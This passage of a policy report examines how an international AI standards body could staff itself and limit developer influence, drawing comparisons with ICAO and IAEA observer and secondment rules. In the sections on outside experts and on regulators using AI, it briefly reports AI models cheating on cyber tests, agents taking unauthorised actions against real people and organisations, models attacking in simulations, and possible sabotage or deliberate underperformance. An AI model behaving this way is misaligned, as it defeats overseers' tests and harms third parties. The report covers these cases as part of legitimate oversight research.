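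| US centre (CAISSI) | About a dozen in 2024 | $10 million a year | – | Araujo and colleagues; ABC News |
| EU AI Office | 125 in late 2025, including lawyers and policy staff | €46.5 million to set up | $52,000–109,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues; Araujo and colleagues |
| METR, a private evaluator | 30 | – | $200,000–340,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | – | – | $241,000–422,000 | Gardhouse and colleagues |

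The best-paid technical staff at the AI Office earn less than half the bottom of the companies' pay range. The company figures are rough because they come from websites where employees report their own pay, and they exclude shares, which would widen the gap. Yet the UK institute grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff while paying well below company rates. Early access to models and plenty of computing power probably helped it recruit. In October, the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

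The AI Office's difficulties are a better guide to what an international body would face. In late 2025 the office was close to its target of 140 staff, but they were spread across six units and only some worked on safety. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the office's hiring problems partly to slow procedures and pressure to balance recruits among the EU's 27 member states. A body modelled on ICAO would have nearly 200 member states.

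The American centre has the opposite problem. It is close to the most advanced companies but has very little money, with a budget about one-eighth of the British institute's. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Its Frontier Assessment team was not hiring as of 30 September, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials were about to leave for the White House. Congress may give the centre firmer support. In June, a House committee approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

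### Experts outside the companies

An AI standards body could draw on the expertise of public AI safety institutes, so it would not necessarily have to borrow from developers. Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the institutes suit the task because they combine technical staff with the standing of a government body. Institutes from several countries already meet in an international network to agree on good practice in testing.

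The UK AI Security Institute's recent work supports Fort's view. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyberattack skills, the sort of flaw that someone without expertise would miss. The institute is also still learning. During another routine test, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened its security and said it has more to do.

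Fort also compares three possible groupings of countries. Fort rates a group of mostly Western and allied members high on expertise and low on legitimacy, and a group with worldwide membership low on expertise and high on legitimacy. A middle option, built around an agreement between the United States and China, is rated high on expertise and medium on legitimacy. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they point to a difficulty for anyone who wants to copy ICAO or the IAEA, since both have worldwide membership. A worldwide body could still use the institutes' experts if its other members trusted experts from a handful of rich countries.

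On some subjects, governments know more than developers. For example, judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge that developers mostly lack. NIST runs a taskforce on AI and national security with participants from more than ten US agencies, including the departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency. However, these governments may not share such knowledge with an international panel.

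A standards body could also find experts at private evaluators and universities. METR, a private evaluator, pays salaries that overlap with the companies' and focuses on the risks from AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But it has only 30 people, and it needs the developers' permission to test a model before release. Universities have more people but less experience with large models, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that some university research depends on company money.

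Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let outsiders test a system without asking its developer. The US centre evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, according to NIST. The UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had about the same cyberattack skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

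A lag of several months is serious for a regulator that must decide this week whether a new model is safe to release, but it matters much less to a drafting panel that works at the pace of ICAO or the IAEA. However, the UK institute's figures cover only cyberattack skills, and outsiders can learn little from a downloaded model about how its developer trained it or monitors it in use.

If an international body had to borrow expertise from developers, the reason would probably be timing rather than money, because it would have to write its first standards before it had finished hiring. The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, and a body with a fifth of that could afford an institute as large as the UK's AI Security Institute.

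### What borrowed experts bring with them

An engineer on loan from a developer has a reason to protect the company, because they have a job there to go back to. People who have left for good are a better test of whether experts always bring the company's interests with them. The UK institute has many of them. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

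Employing former staff of frontier developers has not stopped the AI Security Institute from publishing results that embarrass those companies. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. The report is evidence that former employees don't simply serve their old employers' interests, but it can't show that they are impartial, because outsiders don't know what the institute chose not to publish.

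Former employees may still own shares in the company or hope to return to it. They may also regard its way of testing models as normal, which is harder to correct because it involves no dishonesty. Araujo and colleagues found that critics already worried in 2024 that the institutes' close and productive relationship with industry might affect their impartiality.

These ties weaken with time, but the expertise also goes out of date. Someone who left a developer three years ago has never worked on anything like the models it trains today. A standards body that wanted current knowledge would therefore need to keep recruiting people who had left recently, who have the strongest remaining ties. Nuclear engineering changes more slowly, so a regulator can rely on a former reactor designer's knowledge for much longer.

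Experts borrowed from a government also bring interests. The duties of the American centre, CAISI, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and working with other NIST staff to ensure that the United States dominates international standards. The centre is also the government's main point of contact for industry on testing, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. An evaluator it sent to an international drafting panel might have no link to any company but still have instructions that suited OpenAI or Google.

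How much these interests matter depends on what the panel's borrowed experts provide. If an expert supplies a test that others can run, a rival or a sceptical government can check whether it works. An expert's opinion that a safeguard is "impractical" is much harder to check, and the lender would probably exert most of its influence through such opinions.

### Regulators that use developers' own models

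A small public body can now get some of its expertise from AI. Models can write test software, read thousands of pages of company submissions and search the records of a long test for signs of cheating. That could reduce the information capture that Wagner describes. The UK institute has used frontier models to look for security weaknesses in its own research platform.

A standards body could use AI models to rely less on the developers' human experts, but the best models come from the same developers. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, shows how large this dependence can become. The government is putting in £100 million, and HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. Still, a lab that builds its methods around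 these models would find it expensive to switch suppliers, and its managers might hesitate to criticise the companies. Although the lab is not a regulator, a standards body could easily accept a similar gift.

The body would also have to trust the models' judgement. A model might go easier on its own developer's products, either because of how the developer trained it or because it recognises and favours answers like its own. The UK institute has tested whether frontier models would sabotage safety research, and has tried ways to detect models that deliberately underperform. It also found that models cheat in cyber tests, which suggests they could cheat when assessing other systems too. Drafting a secret test on a developer's servers would also risk confidentiality, because staff would depend on the developer's promise not to look.

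A body could reduce these risks by putting the same question to models from several rival companies, including at least one American and one Chinese company, and by running open-weight models on its own computers for confidential work. The open-weight models would be a few months behind the most capable ones, but using them would make the body more independent. But none of these models is likely to know much about the developers' unpublished training methods, so they would help the body least where human experts are also scarcest.

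### The comparison with nuclear and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had about 2,800 staff in 2024 and a budget of just under $1 billion, roughly a hundred times that of the American AI centre. It keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and its engineers use their own computer programs to check reactor designers' accident calculations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has more than 7,000 people working on aviation safety, not counting air traffic controllers, and a technical centre in New Jersey where it runs tests, including on how cabin materials burn.

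These numbers exaggerate the gap in expertise, because many of the nuclear and aviation staff issue licences and carry out inspections, which the AI institutes don't do. More of the difference arose because officials in both fields inherited laboratories and people who had worked on the technology from the start. The US government built the first nuclear reactors during the Second World War, and aircraft makers between the wars used wing designs from a government research agency, the forerunner of NASA. AI companies, by contrast, had trained models such as GPT-4 before any government had an institute to test them.

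Neither American regulator relies solely on its own expertise, though. The NRC pays the Energy Department's national laboratories for much of its research, and those laboratories also work with reactor companies. For a new type of reactor, the designer supplies most of the test results. The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve much of the detailed design work on its behalf. It had thousands of safety staff, but after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the flight-control software involved to assess it independently.

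AI therefore differs from the older industries in degree, but the difference is large. ICAO's panels and the IAEA's committees draw many of their members from national regulators. The NRC alone has roughly ten times as many staff as the UK institute, the EU AI Office and METR combined, and dozens of other countries have their own nuclear regulators. An AI standards body founded today would probably depend more on company experts than either agency does, especially for rules about how developers train their models. It would depend on them less for tests of finished models, where the institutes have developed skill in three years.

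Relying more on companies for expertise would usually give them more influence, and public expertise reduces that influence only if the people in charge use it. The US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models this year, and CAISI appears to have tested them only days before they went offline. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, those tests seem to have had little effect on what happened. The decision came out of a struggle among people the president listens to, including several business leaders.

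## Observer seats

An observer is an organisation that may attend a body's meetings without being a member. It can usually speak and submit papers, and it sometimes joins the working groups that draft texts, but it can't vote. Companies can also join these discussions in other ways, which differ in whom the participant speaks for and who admitted them.

| Position | Speaks for | Who decides on admission | Vote |
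|---|---|---|---|
| Member | A state | The member states, under the founding treaty | Yes |
| Observer | Its own organisation | The body or committee that holds the meeting | No |
| Company employee on a national delegation | The state | That state's government | Through the state |
| Organisation that answers a consultation | Itself, in writing | The secretariat that sends out the draft | No |

An airline engineer could attend one meeting for an airline association and the next for a government. At the second meeting, the engineer speaks with the authority of a state, and the other delegates may not know who employs the engineer.

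### Who gets a seat at ICAO

ICAO publishes a list of organisations that it may invite to its meetings. ICAO doesn't officially classify them as observers, though several call themselves that. Besides UN agencies and other intergovernmental bodies, the list has 60 non-governmental organisations, including the World Bird Strike Association, several unions, and associations of airlines, airports, aircraft makers and air crash victims' families. Boeing, Airbus and individual airlines are not listed, so they have to attend through an association.

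A place on the list only makes an organisation eligible for an invitation. When a meeting is closed, the body holding it decides which observers to invite, according to *Public participation and access to information at the International Civil Aviation Organisation* (2019), by the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation (ICSA). ICSA represents environmental groups at ICAO but isn't on the list, so ICAO evidently invites some unlisted organisations too.

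The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which represents aviation unions, has had observer status at ICAO since 1995. The ITF's *A Trade Union Guide to ICAO* lists seven panels, committees and groups that its people take part in. In the cabin safety group, its experts have worked with regulators, airlines and aircraft makers on more than a dozen guidance documents. One is a manual on setting the minimum number of cabin crew, on which unions and airlines have opposing interests. Even so, the ITF urges its unions to build relationships with their own governments' representatives, above all those on the ICAO Council. Each Council state has a vote and can often persuade smaller states to support its position.

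The International Air Transport Association (IATA) has the same formal status as the unions and uses it to shape ICAO's agenda. ICAO holds an Air Transport Conference about once every ten years to set priorities and work programmes, and the latest ran from 16 to 20 November 2026. IATA's *ATConf/7* describes the association as the only airline organisation permitted to submit papers and give technical input. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an airline organisation, because ICAO's list also includes associations for express carriers, air cargo and business aviation.

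IATA submitted nine papers to the conference, two of them jointly with the airports' association and three for information only. In one, it asked governments to keep ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme as the single global measure of its kind. In another, it proposed that ICAO develop a toolkit of good regulatory practices, including cost-benefit analysis and impact assessment. The toolkit could matter more to airlines than any one standard, since it would give them an argument against every later rule. A developer with a seat at an AI standards body could make a similar proposal before the body had written any tests.

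Industry observers with separate seats may still present the same opinion. CANSO (2020), the association of air navigation providers, encourages its members to volunteer experts for ICAO panels and working groups. It also meets other industry observers to agree on common positions on ICAO's work. This removes disagreements that ICAO could have learned from, as the decision maker does in Krishna and Morgan's model.

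### Who gets a seat at the IAEA

Under their terms of reference, the Safety Standards Committees can invite an observer permanently or for a single meeting, and an IAEA deputy director general can waive the usual rule that observers pay their own costs. Each committee normally meets twice a year, for up to five working days each time. An organisation following all five committees would therefore need someone in Vienna for up to ten working weeks a year, which an industry association can afford more easily than a small campaign group.

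The terms of reference contain no rule on whether observers may speak or propose work, but in practice they do both. In June 2026 the World Nuclear Association (2026) sent three people to a four-day meeting of the transport safety committee: one of its own staff, one employee of the French nuclear fuel company Orano, and the chief operating officer of ALARA Logistics, who chairs the association's transport working group. He reported to the committee on the industry's difficulties with shipping radioactive material, such as carriers and ports that refuse it, and proposed a new project on the subject. Company staff can thus address national regulators directly, as long as they attend as representatives of an association.

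The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), another industry association, has had a seat for more than 20 years. According to its *About the IAEA*, WNTI takes part in all the work of the transport committee and of the technical expert groups that study particular issues for the committee. WNTI describes the committee as a place where regulators and observers write and revise the transport regulations together. WNTI is also the only non-governmental observer in a separate dialogue between coastal states and the states that ship nuclear fuel and waste past them, so no environmental group is there to question what the industry tells the governments.

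### Industry delegates at ICAO's environment committee

The Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP) prepares ICAO's noise and emissions standards, and critics have studied its observers more closely than those of any other committee at either agency. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate policy, found in *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) that industry delegates outnumbered environmental delegates by 14 to one at the committee's February 2025 meeting. Industry made up about 31% of delegates across the committee's four plenary meetings since the Paris Agreement.

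*Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude* (2025), an announcement by the think tank InfluenceMap, reports that corporate representatives made up 34% of delegates in 2025, and that eight delegates of states were working for aviation or fossil fuel companies at the time. There were seven industry delegates for every environmental delegate in 2019, and ten for every one in 2022. ICAO published the attendance list seven months after the 2025 meeting and left out delegates' company affiliations. InfluenceMap also searched LinkedIn for registered delegates and found many aviation and fossil fuel employees in the working groups that do the committee's research.

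The ratio of 14 to one is less informative than it looks. If industry had 34% of the delegates, environmental groups had about 2.4%, and nearly two-thirds of delegates belonged to neither side. Most of those presumably represented states, and InfluenceMap's ratio leaves out any official from an environment ministry. The ratio is also unstable. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2022) found that the committee admitted seven industry groups and only one environmental group, ICSA. If ICSA sends two people instead of four, the ratio doubles even if industry's delegation stays the same. A change like that probably explains much of the rise since 2019, because industry's share of delegates in 2025 was only slightly above its average.

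The 31% and 34% shares are more reliable figures. They show that companies think the meetings are worth the cost and have people available for every working group, but not that anyone changed a standard. Industry observers have no votes, and an airline, an engine maker and a fuel supplier may want different things. The count also doesn't show who spoke or whose text the committee used. InfluenceMap nevertheless sees "a strong case" of policy capture, under the OECD's definition. Its better evidence is the history of the offsetting scheme, which IATA appears to have proposed, helped develop and then campaigned to weaken.

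The committee's confidentiality rules make such claims hard to test. Meetings are closed to the media, delegates sign non-disclosure agreements, and ICAO doesn't release what participants submit. In 2019 ICSA reported that the agreements for technical working groups exposed observers' representatives to unlimited financial liability, and that ICAO did not publish the directives governing the committee. These rules apply to every observer but hurt environmental groups more, because a campaign group gets much of its power from telling the public what happened in meetings, while an airline association mainly needs to persuade the people in the room.

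ICAO defended its procedures in 2022, after InfluenceMap's first report. Its spokesperson told Eco-Business (*UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks*) that only countries make the decisions and that observers, who include UN environment and climate bodies, provide technical expertise. The spokesperson said non-disclosure agreements were "not unusual" in standard-setting because experts need to discuss privileged technical information freely.

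The reply is correct about who votes, but observers have their influence earlier, when experts choose the options that states will vote on. The spokesperson also said that ICAO is not told whether companies employ the people who represent states. ICAO therefore can't know how often a state's position comes from a company employee.

The argument for confidentiality is stronger than the argument for leaving out affiliations. Manufacturers would hesitate to share engine data that their competitors could read, and AI developers would have even more reason to hesitate, since details of a test for bioweapons skills could help someone build a weapon. But a body can protect technical data and still publish who attended, who employs them and what they asked for. According to InfluenceMap, the UN's climate negotiations publish position papers, and the International Maritime Organization lets authors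 publish their submissions to its environment committee. Neither requires delegates to sign non-disclosure agreements.

### Developers' access to the EU's code of practice

Frontier developers have already had something close to observer seats in the EU. From September 2024, thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission drafted a code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. About 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part, and nearly 400 organisations did.

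*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, describes two levels of access. Model developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies were invited, nearly half the total, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other organisations, about 350 of them, could not attend, and sources told the investigators that they never received the promised minutes. In their own meetings, these organisations submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted on which to have answered. They couldn't unmute themselves. A workshop for civil society was held only after the third draft.

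In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Google was right by head count, since the workshops admitted just over 30 companies, less than a tenth of the organisations taking part. But a count like InfluenceMap's would have made the developers look weak even though they had the best access.

A Commission spokesperson rejected the criticism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with holding workshops for only one group. A better defence would have been that the AI Act treated the companies differently from the start, with providers invited to help draw up the code and everyone else in a supporting role.

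Access seems to have grown more unequal toward the end. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) says that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year, which makes the criticism more credible, but the article is an opinion piece and names no source for this claim.

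It is less clear that the workshops changed the code. The campaigners' best example concerns "large-scale, illegal discrimination", which the second draft listed among the risks that every provider had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for assessing it to become optional, and the third draft made that change. But they made the request in papers to EU member states, so the change could have happened without the workshops. The US government was also pressing the Commission to soften the code.

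The code's voluntary status also gave developers power. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that EU officials had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it, so companies could dilute the text by threatening not to sign. An AI standards body that addressed its standards to states, as ICAO does, would not need companies to sign. It would be more exposed to such threats if it relied on joint declarations like the one governments and companies signed in Paris.

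After the code was published in July 2025, EU officials denied that industry pressure had watered it down, according to Dawn. But Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." CCIA Europe, a technology industry lobby group, still complained in *AI Act* (2025) of a "disproportionate burden" on providers. An association that wants lighter rules has reason to complain about almost any text, so its complaint is only weak evidence that the developers lost on important points.

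### Corporate shares in AI standards committees

Companies can do more than observe in the committees that write technical standards for AI. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are developing standards for the AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Once the European Commission accepts these standards, companies that follow them can presume that they comply with the Act. In the organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, industry experts help draft the text and national standards bodies vote. The Commission has seven officials registered there, who it says attend as observers and neither vote nor take part in the drafting. At ICAO, by contrast, governments have the vote and industry has observer seats.

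CEN and CENELEC don't publish JTC 21's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory reconstructed part of it, mostly from LinkedIn, for *Bias baked in* (2025). It found 143 people who seemed to be involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Academics and think tanks accounted for 16%, and civil society for 9%. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every membership.

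The European Commission has given two accounts of the balance between industry and other experts. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it said there were more than 200 experts and acknowledged that most were from industry, calling this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its later reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

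The membership could have changed between the two, but the categories could equally explain the difference. Consultants might describe themselves as independent, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies. Nobody outside the committee can tell which explanation is right, because its online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

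National bodies hold the votes in JTC 21, and a large company can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One experienced expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but they could influence it beforehand.

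Public funding helps small companies, trade unions and consumer groups take part and gives them some influence. Small Business Standards, which the EU pays to represent small companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. Still, it is unclear whether the committee is balanced. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), but that finding covers only the Commission's conduct.

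Corporate Europe Observatory could find no figures on participation in ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations, more recent than a 2004 study, which found that industry and consultants made up half the participants. In early 2025, a Huawei vice president chaired the two organisations' joint AI committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

These committees are a poor guide to frontier developers' influence. Corporate Europe Observatory named Google among the companies on JTC 21, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The committee deals with uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring, and many of its corporate members come from companies that sell or use such systems. OpenAI and Anthropic would have more reason to send people to a standards body for frontier models.

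The Commission rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, because the rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems and the committee would lose their expertise. An international body would face the same problem. Observer seats are a compromise that lets the body question a developer's engineers while people without a stake in the outcome write the standard.

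### Access without a seat

On 23 September 2026, executives from three companies briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The only briefer from outside the companies was the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was scheduled to speak first, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). None of the companies has a standing seat at the Council, which can invite anyone it considers competent to give it information.

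The executives used the occasion to describe the standards they wanted. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify commitments. Both wanted a system for reporting incidents.

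Governments and companies agreed to several of these things in Paris seven weeks later. This is weak evidence that the briefings worked, because twenty governments had published their own call for standards and verification two days before the Council met.

Delangue asked for mandatory sharing of complete records of what AI agents do, which a developer of closed models might find less welcome. He also warned against letting fear drive decisions. The Council heard this disagreement because each company spoke for itself. If an AI standards body copied ICAO and admitted only associations, the companies could settle such differences in private first. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could serve as one such association. ICAO needs associations because it could never seat hundreds of airlines. A body for frontier AI would deal with far fewer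 companies and could give each its own seat.

For OpenAI or Anthropic, a seat in the plenary would probably add little. Their chief executives can already talk to heads of government, and neither IATA nor the World Nuclear Association has comparable public prominence. A seat in a drafting group would be much more useful. Altman can call for common standards in a speech to the Security Council, but influencing details such as how many attempts a test allows or which safeguards stay switched on requires attending meetings month after month. A permanent seat would also help developers that aren't invited to speak at the UN, including smaller ones with reasons to challenge the leading developers' claims.

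Observer seats could also make developers' lobbying easier to see. If the body published every paper with its author's name, an AI safety institute could check a developer's claim that a test was impractical, and journalists could compare that claim with the company's speeches. Under rules like those of ICAO's environment committee, a seat would give developers access with very little public scrutiny. Developers might accept publication if it made their claims more believable, but those with good private access have less to gain from it. They could also use both channels, presenting a moderate position in the meeting while taking a harder line with ministers in private. The body could make that more difficult by publishing a record of its own private contacts with companies, though it couldn't control what they told governments.

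## Seconded experts

A seconded expert can help write a standard, whereas an observer can only try to persuade the people writing it. In a secondment, an outside sponsor lends a person to an organisation and pays all or most of the cost. The secondee works in the secretariat for a few years, then usually returns to their old job.

Unlike a secondee, an ordinary recruit has no job waiting at their former employer. Shin Whan Kim, who heads the IAEA's nuclear power engineering section, worked for 28 years at KEPCO E&C, a South Korean company that designs nuclear plants, before joining the agency in 2021, according to NENE's speaker profile *Shin Whan Kim, IAEA*. People often call moves in either direction between industry and public bodies the "revolving door". Consultants have a looser tie to the organisation than recruits or secondees, because they do one defined task with an end date. The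 IAEA had 280 consultants on its regular budget in June 2025, and it engages them as individuals rather than as representatives of a company, according to IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025).

Nuclear companies also lend staff to their own association, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Energoatom's *Arkadii Vtoroi* describes how the Ukrainian operator sent six employees to WANO's Paris centre, where such loans usually last two to three years. Operators run WANO for their own benefit, so a secondee's loyalty to the industry causes no conflict there, but it could at ICAO or the IAEA.

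### ICAO's secondment policy

ICAO accepts secondees from governments, from international organisations outside the UN's common staff system, and from "educational, scientific, research or other institutions" (ICAO, 2022). It can take them for specialised expertise it lacks, for urgent help with a new task, or for work it has no money to do. The UN General Assembly restricted the UN's own use of free staff to the first two grounds in 1997, after developing countries complained about how many officers rich countries had placed in the peacekeeping department. ICAO's third ground is much broader, since an agency on a tight budget can always name work it can't afford.

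The sponsor and ICAO sign a written agreement for up to three years. They can extend it, and the policy sets no maximum total length. Secondees normally serve at grades up to P-5, the highest professional grade below director. A Council committee must approve a post one grade higher, and the President of the Council must approve the candidate chosen for it.

Experts seconded to ICAO should not make financial or policy decisions, although they may supervise other people's work. They answer to ICAO's Secretary General, do not represent their sponsor and may not accept its instructions. They also sign a conflict-of-interest declaration. They must tell their supervisor immediately about any actual, perceived or potential conflict, and ICAO must resolve it in its own favour.

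Other clauses leave the sponsor with some control over the secondee. A sponsor can discipline a secondee separately from ICAO, and can agree with the Secretary General that the secondee will work remotely from another city. ICAO advertises most vacancies publicly but posts the signed agreements on its Council's website, so outsiders may struggle to learn who sponsored whom.

Secondees must wait six months after their secondment ends before ICAO will consider them for a paid job, unless they came through its schemes for junior staff. Former national representatives on the Council must also wait six months before they can become secondees. These rules seem meant to stop insiders from using their connections to get jobs at ICAO. The policy sets no waiting period for secondees returning to their sponsor, or for company engineers joining ICAO as secondees.

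ICAO doesn't define "other institutions". The phrase could include a company, but it follows a list of educational, scientific and research bodies, which suggests that it means similar organizations. On its vacancies page, ICAO also describes secondments as offers from "governments and other official bodies". A developer that offered an engineer in its own name would probably meet resistance.

Asking its government to act as sponsor would be easier for the developer, because the policy doesn't require the sponsor to employ the secondee. In letters advertising vacancies, ICAO lets governments either deposit the money with ICAO in advance or take full responsibility for the secondee's pay in a "gratis" arrangement. Nothing in the policy prevents a government from billing the developer for a gratis secondee's pay.

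### The IAEA's cost-free experts

The IAEA calls its secondees "cost-free experts". Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that helps recruit them, notes that they are cost-free only to the IAEA. The IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019) divides them into three types.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The IAEA, with money from the donor state | The donor, directly | The donor and the IAEA |
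| Status | IAEA staff | Contractor | Contractor |
| First term | One to two years | Up to two years | Up to two years |
| Maximum | Seven years, including other IAEA service | Three years | Three years |

Type C is for donors from developing countries whose currencies are not convertible. For each type A post, the donor state proposes at least three candidates and the IAEA chooses among them. The IAEA usually starts the process by requesting an expert, but a state can also offer to fund one for a particular programme, and the IAEA then checks whether it needs one. American practice has sometimes been less open. According to SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts* (2004), a policy of the US group that oversees support for safeguards, the IAEA had in some cases already found a suitable person by the time it finalised its request.

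Type A experts may not manage or supervise staff, represent the IAEA, formulate policy or make decisions. They also may not accept instructions from any government or other outside authority. The IAEA's guide lists no such restrictions for types B and C, whose conditions are set by contract. The agency uses the same form of contract for its consultants and has strengthened the clauses on conflicts of interest and commercial advantage, so type B and C experts might work under similar terms.

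Only type A experts may see confidential safeguards information, which can include details of how a company's plant works. Safeguards agreements, under which states open their plants to inspectors, limit such details largely to the IAEA's Board and to staff who need them for their duties. Type A experts are staff, and American ones in the safeguards department have the same rights and responsibilities as regular employees, according to SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts and Junior Professional Officers* (2017). An AI standards body would need a similar rule before it let one developer's engineer read another's test results, although the rule couldn't make engineers forget those results after returning to their employer.

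A type A expert receives an IAEA salary, which would probably mean a large pay cut for an engineer from a frontier developer, while a type B expert can stay on the donor's payroll. The engineers an AI body most wanted might therefore agree to come only on type B terms, which have fewer fixed safeguards.

### How many there are and who pays for them

ICAO's use of secondees grew quickly in the 2010s. The UN inspector Lozinskiy counted 19 in 2010 and 95 in 2017 (*Review of Management and Administration in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*, 2019). At the end of 2024 there were 83, 70 of them provided free of charge, according to ICAO (2025). In total, 117 people worked as secondees at some point that year. ICAO advertises secondments at professional grades, where it had 359 staff of its own, or roughly four for every secondee.

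ICAO's workforce figures don't show who sponsors its seconded experts, but its letters suggest that most sponsors are governments. ICAO has trouble finding enough sponsors. Its vacancies page lists dozens of posts, many open until somebody offers a suitable candidate. They include posts for experts on drones, sustainable fuels and ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme, subjects in which companies have a large stake. A sponsor with a qualified person available would often face little competition.

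The IAEA's main staffing report covers people paid from the regular budget, so it leaves out cost-free experts. The best figures come from the United States, whose support programme for safeguards sponsored more than 170 cost-free experts between 1977 and early 2004. Contracts generally last two years, so about a dozen would have been in Vienna at any one time. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) that another 22 countries and the European Commission run support programmes. In 2022, the American programme provided $31 million in cash and other help, including technical experts.

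Most of these experts work on safeguards, but some do work closely related to safety standards. IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Officer (Advanced Reactor Technologies) (P3), US-Funded Cost Free Expert* advertised a two-year post in the section that develops standards for reactor design. The work covers small modular reactors and fusion plants, which several American companies hope to sell. The expert would organise meetings of specialists, write technical reports and advise states on applying the standards. Someone who had spent five years assessing the safety of such reactors for a reactor designer could qualify.

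### Whether sponsors gain influence

There is little direct evidence that a sponsor has changed a standard through a secondee, but there is better evidence that sponsors influence what the agencies work on. Findlay (2016) concluded in *What Price Nuclear Governance?* that voluntary money and seconded experts helped the IAEA fill gaps but distorted its planning and priorities. Donors often earmark money for activities they favour. The IAEA's nuclear security officials told US auditors that they respond to states' requests as resources allow, taking account of conditions on the funding (GAO, *Nuclear Security*). Each donor also receives a report, which other countries don't see, on how the agency spent its contribution.

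These findings are about governments, and mostly about money, so they are only indirect evidence about companies. Lozinskiy criticised ICAO for relying too much on people who are not staff, but worried mainly about lost institutional memory and poor workforce planning rather than bias.

The lack of direct evidence is not very reassuring, because a secondee's influence would be hard to detect. IAEA safety guides list contributors and their organisations, so readers can spot a reactor company's employee, but a type A expert would presumably be listed under the IAEA. Observers and national delegates openly represent an organisation or country, whereas a secondee's draft reaches governments as the secretariat's own work.

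### Developers' staff in government

Frontier developers' staff already move into government, but mostly as ordinary recruits rather than on secondment. Former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees lead the UK's AI Security Institute. In the United States, Paul Christiano, who led a research team at OpenAI until 2021, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and its name has since changed again to CAISSI. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic in 2025.

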